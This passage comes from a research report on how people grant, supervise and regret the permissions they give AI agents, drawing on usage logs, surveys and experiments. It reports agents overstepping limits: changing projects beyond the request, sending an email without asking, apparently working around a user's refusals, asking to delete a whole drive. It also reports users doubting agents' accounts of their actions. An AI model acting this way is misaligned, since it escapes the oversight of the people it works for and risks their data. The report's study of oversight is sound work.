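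Better models are another possible explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell by 39% while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as you would expect if the agent needed less help. But those employees were also gaining experience, and another model judged whether their tasks had succeeded. Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the longer turns, because the increase was gradual, without a jump at each release. I would expect some smoothing anyway, since people need time to discover what a new model can do.

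Fatigue would also push people towards auto-approve. The company could test this by checking whether users turn the setting on after days with unusually many prompts. For now, the doubling is decent evidence that heavy users work with fewer prompts, but it only weakly suggests that an individual user comes to trust the agent more.

### Why interruptions rise

Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to have still been paying attention. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Part of the increase in interruptions is automatic, because users on auto-approve can't stop an action by refusing permission and have to interrupt it instead.

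Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate by themselves, because they give users more opportunities to interrupt. If a user has the same small chance of interrupting at every action, a rate of 5% per turn becomes 9% once turns contain about 84% more actions. Anthropic's June study found a larger difference, with about five actions per message from novices and about twelve from experts. Turn length could therefore account for much of the increase, though the numbers don't transfer directly because the study rated expertise at the task, not experience with Claude Code. Experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more correction, as Anthropic notes.

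In Anthropic's classification of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

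Users mostly correct an agent after it has finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This changed little over time. But they pushed back after about 46% of their messages, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. People who let the agent write nearly all the code pushed back about as often as people who wrote it themselves. That is a lot of oversight, and it suits software, where a developer can usually fix or discard a bad change, but it would have come too late for Ana's recordings.

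Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in only about 3% of turns. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' sample had chosen to publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, so the sample may not be typical. Anthropic's sample is much larger, but outsiders can't inspect it.

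### Records beyond Claude Code

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, the service that other companies use to build agents. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. A model made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

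The largest set of records covers 13.5 million Copilot sessions, which Liu and colleagues analysed. The sessions included about 775 million tool calls, of which 17% were terminal commands, or roughly 130 million in a week. The listed fields include how long each call took and whether it succeeded, but not whether anyone had approved it. GitHub (2026) lets Copilot users choose between default approvals, bypassing approvals, and an "Autopilot" in which agents approve their own actions. One reason to leave the default is how often the agent stops for approval. In two short tests for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), it stopped nine times in one and 13 times in the other.

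OpenAI's published figures on approval come largely from its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions there stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval. Employees of an AI company may not be typical users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex adoption, found that the move from chatbots to agents was largest inside OpenAI and smallest among individual users.

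Researchers can study public configuration files without relying on the companies. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using these files to compare projects that grant agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) contains 18,167 such files, but an earlier study by the same researchers found that most projects had only instruction files. Like the notes in Ana's CLAUDE.md, these give an agent instructions but don't enforce them. Some developers also keep their settings in a separate personal repository, where a search of the project would miss them.

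The files show some access that developers may not have thought about. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public projects. Of those that connected to outside tools through MCP, 24.5% had at least one tool without a fixed version, so the software could change after the developer had reviewed it. The study did not measure whether this caused harm.

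Agents also run in automated workflows, where nobody is waiting to answer approval prompts, so the limits have to be set beforehand. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found such workflows in more than 6,000 of the 196,000 GitHub projects searched. Their safeguards varied, and projects often later removed the workflows. A removal might follow a failure, a large bill or a switch to another tool, and the file history may not show the reason.

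### What the logs leave out

None of the approval rates above comes with response times, which would give a little evidence of whether users were paying attention, though not of why they approved. An approval half a second after a long command appears is unlikely to reflect careful reading, but a slow one may only mean that the user was doing something else.

Logs are even less informative about what people do after a failure. If a user loses files and returns to manual approval, the logged change of settings looks like any other. A user's records stop in the same way whether they gave up on agents or finished a project. Baumann and colleagues' collection misses sessions where the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because the tool publishes logs only alongside saved code. If such sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from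 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100.

Anthropic could learn more from data it already has. Its safety systems flag sessions that contain harmful actions, and its telemetry covers permission modes and standing rules. Comparing users' settings before and after a flagged session would show whether they narrowed the agent's access and for how long. Researchers would still need to ask users for their reasons and find those who had stopped using the agent.

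## What users say about access and oversight

Usage logs don't record why people clicked what they did. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners for their reasons, starting with 18 interviews between June and August 2026. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, 13 worked for large companies, and 14 used agents every day. The researchers then based a survey on the interview themes, and 115 other practitioners completed it. Eight of them said they had not noticed agents asking for permission, perhaps because they used a setting that turns off these requests, so 107 answered the questions about permissions.

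### What practitioners will let an agent do

Respondents compared kinds of request with one another and could choose several answers.

| Answer | Request or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | The agent works in an isolated or controlled environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | The access has a clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
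| More likely to grant | They trust the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | The request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
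| Would never grant | Root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deleting files | 23.4% |

More people chose limits on what the agent can reach than trust in the tool or its maker. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, many of them seem to grant access because they see the risk as small, whatever they think of the agent.

Nearly all respondents preferred read-only access, which stops an agent from deleting Ana's recordings but still lets it open a file of passwords. Most also said they would never give an agent sensitive data, so they may have been thinking of source code when they answered the question about read access.

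Far fewer people ruled out deletion than ruled out root access. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. An agent had once asked this person for permission to delete the C drive, the main drive of a Windows computer. The habit would probably have saved Ana's interviews, since she would have had to look for the folder herself.

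Permissions also didn't always match what people wanted done. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed but the user hadn't asked for.

### How closely they read

When asked how they handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers add up to more than 100%, so some people do different things at different times. Some also check particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

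Much of the variation in how closely users check an agent's requests depends on the stakes. About three-quarters of users (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost a third are more careful at work than on personal projects. Users may be saving their time for the requests that matter most.

But 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because the figure is self-reported. When asked about attention in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. People may find it easier to claim to be attentive than to claim a specific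 habit.

Prompts are only one part of oversight. Most respondents (69.2%) said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. At least ten people must have chosen both the first and last answers, possibly because they watch some tasks and leave others alone. One interviewee, for example, was comfortable letting an agent write unit tests (small automatic checks on code) unattended.

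### Deadlines, backups and sandboxes

One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing, have the agent generate the code, test it and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. A deadline leaves less time to read what the agent is doing, but it doesn't make the agent any safer. Testing at the end can show that the code works, but it may not reveal that the agent deleted a folder the code never uses.

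In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes read less of the reasoning an agent displays, or skip it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined these three causes, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how common each one is.

Backups reduce the harm from inattention. The interviewee who prefers to delete files personally also relies on backups and on Git, a system that stores earlier versions of a project. These are sensible precautions, but Git can restore only what someone has saved to it, and an agent that can reach a backup may be able to delete that too. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how. A product could check fairly easily whether Git has a copy of a file, but it would be harder to find out whether Ana keeps another copy on a disconnected disk.

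Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox. They let it act freely there and expected it to ask before doing anything outside. That is a reasonable way to save effort if everything in the sandbox is replaceable.

### Trust without belief

The interviewee who would read nothing before a deadline also said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims." They wondered which files the agent was opening and found it hard to tell from its displayed reasoning.

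The seemingly contradictory remark fits the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, because someone can accept a risk while doubting the agent's account of what it did. They may also be trusting something other than the agent. Three other interviewees said their confidence came partly from controlled environments or from safeguards their employers provided. If such a person says in a survey that they trust an agent, they may not trust the same agent on their own laptop.

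In the survey of 115 people, 62.6% doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported, yet 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave. At least 41 respondents must have said both. One said they understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted the agent's reports.

Almost half of the interviewees, by contrast, said they had only a partial understanding or none. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it is easier to tick "full understanding" in a survey than to explain to an interviewer how an agent decides when to ask permission.

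### Why an approval may not show a preference

Some permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict or make later ones. Salerno and colleagues argue that a product should not treat repeated approval alone as consent to the same action in future, because people can approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work.

Suppose a developer on a deadline approves every request to install outside software, and such a system then stops asking about installations. A week later the developer has time to read a request and would refuse it, but the system no longer asks, so it never gets the refusal that would correct its mistake.

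Some repeated approvals express a preference. Nearly a third of respondents (31.8%) said they watch less closely once an agent has performed reliably, and they might be glad to see fewer prompts. But a click that expresses a preference looks the same as one that doesn't. A product could propose a standing rule and ask the user to confirm it later, when they aren't in the middle of a task, or give less weight to approvals made within a second of the prompt.

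When users refuse an agent's request, they may mean "don't run this command" or "don't try to do this at all". One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt that it had got around the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. The researchers want products to let users say which kind of refusal they mean.

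Respondents also wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done (57.9%) and finer control over its access (56.1%). Records would help people investigate a loss, but many already skip what the agent shows them. One respondent asked for an agent that could use only selected folders and tools, so that they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time.

### Larger surveys of developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger annual survey. In its *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents at work.

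| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four favourable answers and reports that 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI, up from 31% the year before. Most of that increase may be due to the question, which appears to have been worded differently in the earlier survey. The most popular answer covers only output that is easy to check, but trust matters most when a person can't fully check the work. Under a stricter reading, about 23% trust AI for many tasks.

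The question was also about output, which a developer can inspect before using, but it is too late for that check once something has been deleted. Developers seem to keep AI away from systems where mistakes can do serious harm. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

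Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April, which asked about agents directly. Of those surveyed, 60% block agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. Use of agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the previous annual survey. Over the same period, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was one fell from 56% to 44%. Different people answered the two surveys, so individual developers may not have changed their minds.

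Those answers suggest tighter control than Anthropic's logs do, since most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Both findings could be accurate, because a developer who once gave a standing approval may still feel that the agent makes no unapproved changes, even if that approval covers commands they didn't anticipate.

### People who are not programmers

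The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research*. Each person read about three versions of one of five financial services, with the AI acting more independently each time. The figures are the shares who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

| What the AI does | Everyone | People who have used AI | Moving money between accounts | Managing insurance |
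|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends only | 36% | 48% | 24% | 46% |
| Acts with permission each time | 30% | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Acts alone within goals set in advance | 20% | 28% | 16% | 24% |

People were less willing to use an AI that acted more independently, but the task mattered about as much. They were as willing to let an AI manage their insurance alone as to let one just advise them on moving money. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, which may have led them to rate the later ones lower.

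The answers also depended on how directly the question mentioned access. Only 13% were willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, but 24% would use the advice-only money service, whose description says that the AI checks their bank accounts. People may agree to access more readily when it comes as part of something useful, as it does when an agent asks for permission halfway through a task.

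People who trusted AI were more willing to delegate to it. Among people who used AI at least monthly, the FCA found that 51% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them were likely to use the independent version, compared with 21% of those who did not. Those who trusted it were also more likely to believe they could complain through a formal route if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong (39% compared with 18%). No such route exists, so some of their willingness to delegate may depend on protection they don't have.

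In practice, few respondents gave AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. Among those who used it for tasks such as budgeting, 14% did, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed.

In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,126 adult US citizens, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight. The same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. On that question, the figure was 52% among people who used AI daily and 8% among those who never did. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable with it may use it more.

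Australians seemed warier in a survey of 1,442 adults by Conjointly, a market research firm. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking first. The most acceptable task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow. Much of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from their questions, since it seems unlikely that Americans are more relaxed about an AI answering their messages than Australians are about a shopping list. YouGov's figure also includes people who answered "probably".

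### Who answers, and whether they do what they say

Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts, social media and online communities. They warn that people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. Even a random sample of 107 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Stack Overflow's trust question had more than 130 times as many answers, but a bigger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. Our World in Data points out that people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see its survey. Someone who gave up on agents after losing files might not see it, and would have little reason to answer a survey meant for agent users. The FCA and YouGov adjusted their samples to resemble the population and included people who don't use AI, but they surveyed only people who had joined an online panel.

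Reports of carelessness are probably more reliable than reports of care, because most practitioners know they are supposed to read permission prompts and have little reason to invent a habit of skimming them. In this sample, the true share who approve by default is therefore probably at least the reported 20.6%, and the share who read carefully is probably no more than about 47.7%.

The size of the gap is unknown and can't be measured from approval rates alone. Salerno and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an eye-tracking study, in which developers did not review code labelled as AI-written the way they said they would.

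Saying "never" is also easy in a survey, where refusing root access has no consequences. On a real system, a user who refuses may lose an hour if an installation fails without it. Researchers could measure the gap between what people say and what they do by asking them how they handle permission prompts and then, with their consent, recording what they approve and how long they take.

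## Experiments on permission decisions

In August 2026, Yan compared what people said they would let an assistant do with what they later approved. Researchers can also use an experiment to show every participant the same unwanted requests and count how many people refuse them, which they can't do with usage logs. Experiments are less realistic, though, because the files and money involved are usually imaginary.

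### Three ways to supervise the same day

In Yan's study, 113 people who lived in the US and worked outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant organized an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finalized the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each request described the action in plain words, so nobody had to interpret a command.

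One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, the last group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories, so the assistant took them without asking.

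| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions ran in all three groups, so no group blocked more overreach by refusing everything.

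The rules cut the number of prompts by 40% but saved only about 13 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan's totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds writing their rules, setup time that would matter less over weeks of use.

The screening model flagged every case of overreach, and people approved 46% of those cases. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all of the overreach, but the user would also have lost the ride to the airport.

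### What happened to the timesheet

One of the seven cases of overreach was a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet. The user had wanted some items deleted that day, including a duplicate itinerary, but not the timesheet. The table shows how often people approved each case when asked.

| Request | Approved each action | Model screened first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
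| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

In the standing-rules group, 29 people had asked to decide about deletions themselves, and 17 of them approved deleting the timesheet. Yan's totals imply that five of the other six had let the assistant delete automatically and one had forbidden it. The assistant therefore deleted the timesheet in 22 of 35 cases (63%), compared with about 36% in each of the other groups.

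Some of the seven actions may have been welcome. Most people were happy to have the assistant call the airport, and an approval gives the assistant permission it didn't have before. But the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61% when the call is excluded.

People who chose "never" saw no prompts, so those who saw them were probably more permissive than average. This can't explain the whole difference, because overreaching actions also ran most often in the standing-rules group when everyone in it is counted. Haste doesn't obviously explain it either. People in this group took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with eight for those who approved everything, although their rules had already handled the easiest decisions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or assumed that any request that reached them was reasonable. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the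 study doesn't show why.

Uneven recruitment is another concern. The first 100 submissions left usable records from only 16 people in the standing-rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other two, and Yan then recruited more participants for the standing-rules group alone. The late recruits didn't cause the result, since the gap between standing rules and approving each action was even larger without them, at 25.0 points. But assigning people to the three groups with equal probability would very rarely produce groups this unequal, so perhaps more people gave up partway when they had to write rules. Those who stayed might then differ from the other groups in patience or care.

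Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, and none of the five ratings they gave afterwards differed reliably between the standing-rules group and either of the others. A company surveying these users would have had no sign that one design let more overreach through.

### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

The standing rules blocked little because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Across the group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and rules allowed the other 15 automatically.

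The categories were broad, which is one good reason to choose "ask". A rule against all deletion would have blocked deleting the duplicate itinerary as well as the timesheet, and it would have been useless to Ana when she wanted her temporary files deleted. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, though they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

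Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category, such as paying a small fee for something the user had requested and buying an add-on the user had not requested. In the standing-rules group, people answered the two examples differently in 66 cases. Of those, 53 became "ask" rules, which is reasonable because no single rule would have fitted both answers. In another 22 cases, people answered "never" twice or "automatically" twice. Only 11 of those became the matching rule, so half the time people with a consistent and definite preference did not commit to it in advance.

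Some of them also acted against what they had said. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to the example, chosen "ask" for the rule and then received a prompt for the action itself. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. The earlier questions were hypothetical and brief, so some people may have changed their minds when they saw a particular request. But "ask" doesn't protect people who worry about deciding badly when tired or hurried, because they still have to decide at each prompt.

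Participants in a shopping experiment showed a similar reluctance. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people play customers and decide how far an agent could go in buying clothes or booking hotels. Even in the most favourable cases, where the choice suited the customer, was available at a normal price and could be returned or cancelled, participants withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, mostly by choosing "confirm first". Two of the participants were co-authors, but the result was much the same without them (25 of 45).

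Even a "never" rule protects people only if the software recognises which actions the rule covers. Yan used fixed labels in the experiment but separately tested a model that assigned tools to categories from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules using this model, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. The model also labelled some of the harder-to-classify tools inconsistently across repeated runs.

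### What people let an agent share

If people won't write firm rules, a product could try to infer rules from their choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". In five of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

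Participants' decisions depended heavily on the setting, and also on the tool. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. In travel scenarios, they chose it for 43.9% of calendar requests and 17.8% of cloud storage requests, probably because the cloud requests involved documents such as passport scans. People under 25 chose "always" more often than people over 55 (35.0% compared with 25.5%), and people more familiar with AI tools chose it more often than those less familiar.

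Nobody shared exactly what the task needed in every decision. Only 3.0% of people never shared too much, and 8.9% never withheld something necessary. Nine in ten people shared too much in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, even though every permission question warned them that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

Some of the oversharing happened because participants didn't recognise which data was unnecessary. They had also marked the data they thought each task needed. When they wrongly marked something as necessary, they went on to share it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly marked something as unnecessary, they still shared it about 38% of the time, perhaps because they thought it harmless or not worth arguing over.

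Oversharing was most common for data that seemed unimportant. People shared the name of an online workspace unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, but withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases, even when the task required it. The total number of unnecessary permissions therefore somewhat exaggerates the danger. The researchers also judged what a task "needed" from lists they had written for their invented tools, and another designer might have written different lists.

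### Caution when an agent makes a mistake

Wu and colleagues report that people became less willing to grant permission when the agent mistakenly asked for unnecessary data. The share who never chose "always" rose from 17.2% for ordinary requests to 25.6% for faulty ones, a difference of about 17 people.

This is weaker evidence of lost trust than it sounds. Only a quarter of the scenarios were faulty, so people had fewer chances to choose "always" in them, which would tend to raise the share who never did. Having fewer questions can't explain why the share who never chose "never" fell from 32.0% to 21.2%. But a person can refuse an unnecessary item because it is unnecessary, without trusting the agent less. To find out whether a mistake damages trust, researchers would need to compare the same people's answers to ordinary requests before and after it.

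### How well past choices predict later ones

Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones, their answers about themselves and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Without the person's earlier choices, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Always guessing "share" would have been slightly more accurate, because people agreed to share in 69% of the decisions. Adding examples from one to four earlier scenarios raised accuracy to 77.7%.

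The system's errors matter more than its average accuracy suggests. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the 2,319 cases where people had refused, or about 350 times. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, although most of those errors were refusals to share data that people would have shared. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only about a quarter of requests, and a person would have to decide the rest.

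The researchers also tested only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers to ordinary requests were for one occasion only, with an instruction to ask again, so the 85.1% figure doesn't cover them. Predicting firm preferences is useful, but people who gave one-time answers hadn't consented to later requests. In these cases, people most resemble Yan's participants, who wanted to keep deciding for themselves.

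Shimizu and colleagues trained a similar predictor on each person's own shopping decisions. It correctly predicted whether someone would allow an automatic purchase 82% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that person's more common answer. But for the one participant who judged all 270 cases, a predictor trained on either clothing or hotel decisions was only about 31% accurate on the other category, where random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. Participants overall allowed automatic purchases in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothing. An agent that has learned how someone buys clothes may therefore be unable to predict what they would let it book, let alone what they would let it delete.

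### Regret over a good email

Wu and colleagues' participants decided on hypothetical requests. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' OpenClaw experiment watched a working agent act, although the email went only to a test account. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students also rated the success of each task and their desire to check the result.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
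|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to hand in | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

All 20 students complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. One worried about sending it unchecked but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is dissatisfaction with an action the user had not authorised, even when the result was good. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows an error, and from the confusion of operators who, unlike these students, don't understand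 what an automated system has done.

The task was to write and send the email, so it is debatable whether sending it was unauthorised. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but argued that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student seems to have treated the instruction as permission to prepare the email and expected to give final approval separately. Similarly, a human assistant asked to send a sensitive letter might reasonably show it to their boss before posting it.

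OpenClaw overreached more clearly in the schedule task, where it saved a file the students had not requested. Eight of them wrote that this surprised them, but average trust in that task was still 3.85, well above the 3.10 for the email they had requested. They were apparently less bothered by a small, visible and reversible surprise than by a requested action they couldn't undo.

The email was also the least successful task, so part of the drop in trust may reflect a weaker result. That seems unlikely to explain the whole reaction, because the wish for approval rose by much more than success fell. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without offering a preview. An agent that showed a draft first might have caused no regret. When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation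 prompts.

### Actions that can't be undone

Across these experiments, many people wanted to be asked before an irreversible action. Shimizu and colleagues found that participants agreed most about items that customers could not return, where nearly everyone chose "confirm first". They disagreed much more about suspicious bargains or items that didn't suit the customer's taste.

People may want an agent to ask before acting without intending to refuse. Of the 34 participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action, 12 let the assistant delete the timesheet, although the request said "permanently". The same number agreed to $12 of travel insurance. Those who allowed the deletion may have thought that nobody would miss an old timesheet, or they may not have worried about a fictional one. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering to move the same file to the trash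 for some people and to delete it permanently for others.

People may care as much about who will see an action as about whether it is permanent. A public post was the least popular request in all three of Yan's groups, and the students reacted most strongly to an email that would reach a professor. But people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, so contact with outsiders isn't enough to cause concern. Unlike the call, the email and the post could embarrass the user in front of people they know.

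Who takes the final step may also matter. Pochampally and colleagues classed the assignment check as irreversible because a student can't easily undo handing in the wrong file, but participants felt the least need to approve this task. The agent only identified the right file, and the student handed it in. If this explains the ratings, people should be comfortable with an agent that suggests which files to delete but lets them do the deleting, as was the interviewee who preferred to delete files personally.

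These experiments don't show how people respond to an agent's request to delete something valuable. The students' tasks included no deletions, and the timesheet had little obvious value.

### Whether asking protects people

Asking people to approve each action provided some protection. In Yan's study, they refused about six in ten cases of overreach, all of which would have run under full auto-approve. They approved the other four in ten, but fatigue was probably not the main cause, since a session had only 18 prompts.

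The contents of a permission prompt seem to make a large difference to people's decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copied the full invoice rows into a file, then asked to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name looked fine, and only the earlier copying step showed that the file contained more than the totals.

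With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Approval fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. Approval was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt arranged the same information around a plain statement of the consequence, in this case that the attachment contained material from the full invoices.

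Each version had only 20 users, and the difference between the last two could be chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The conventional prompt also left out the user's restriction, which a real user might remember setting, so the 55.0% may be too high for people supervising their own agents. Still, the results support the earlier argument that a prompt can't protect people well if it doesn't show what they could lose.

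People also approved fewer safe requests with the consequence statement (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%), and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. At 33 seconds each, 40 prompts would take about 22 minutes. Hossain and colleagues also found no improvement over the log for violations that depended on several connected steps. In both versions, 7 of 30 got through.

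Prompts can save time overall. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Many users had been unhappy with checking everything at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps. These results on speed and preference don't show that people would stop a destructive action.

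Unsafe requests were also unusually common in the two experiments that counted approvals of them, at seven in 18 for Yan and one in two for Hossain and colleagues. Habituation should be a greater problem when almost every request is harmless. But people might read requests more carefully if the files were their own. A more realistic test would give people weeks of ordinary work with an occasional unsafe request. They would work on files they had reason to care about, with a hidden backup in case they approved an unsafe request.

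## Cases in which agents destroyed data

Several people have publicly described how an agent destroyed data they needed. Most had set a limit they expected to prevent it. The first account is usually the victim's own social media post, so parts of each story rest on one person's word, and press reports have added mistakes.

### SaaStr's code freeze

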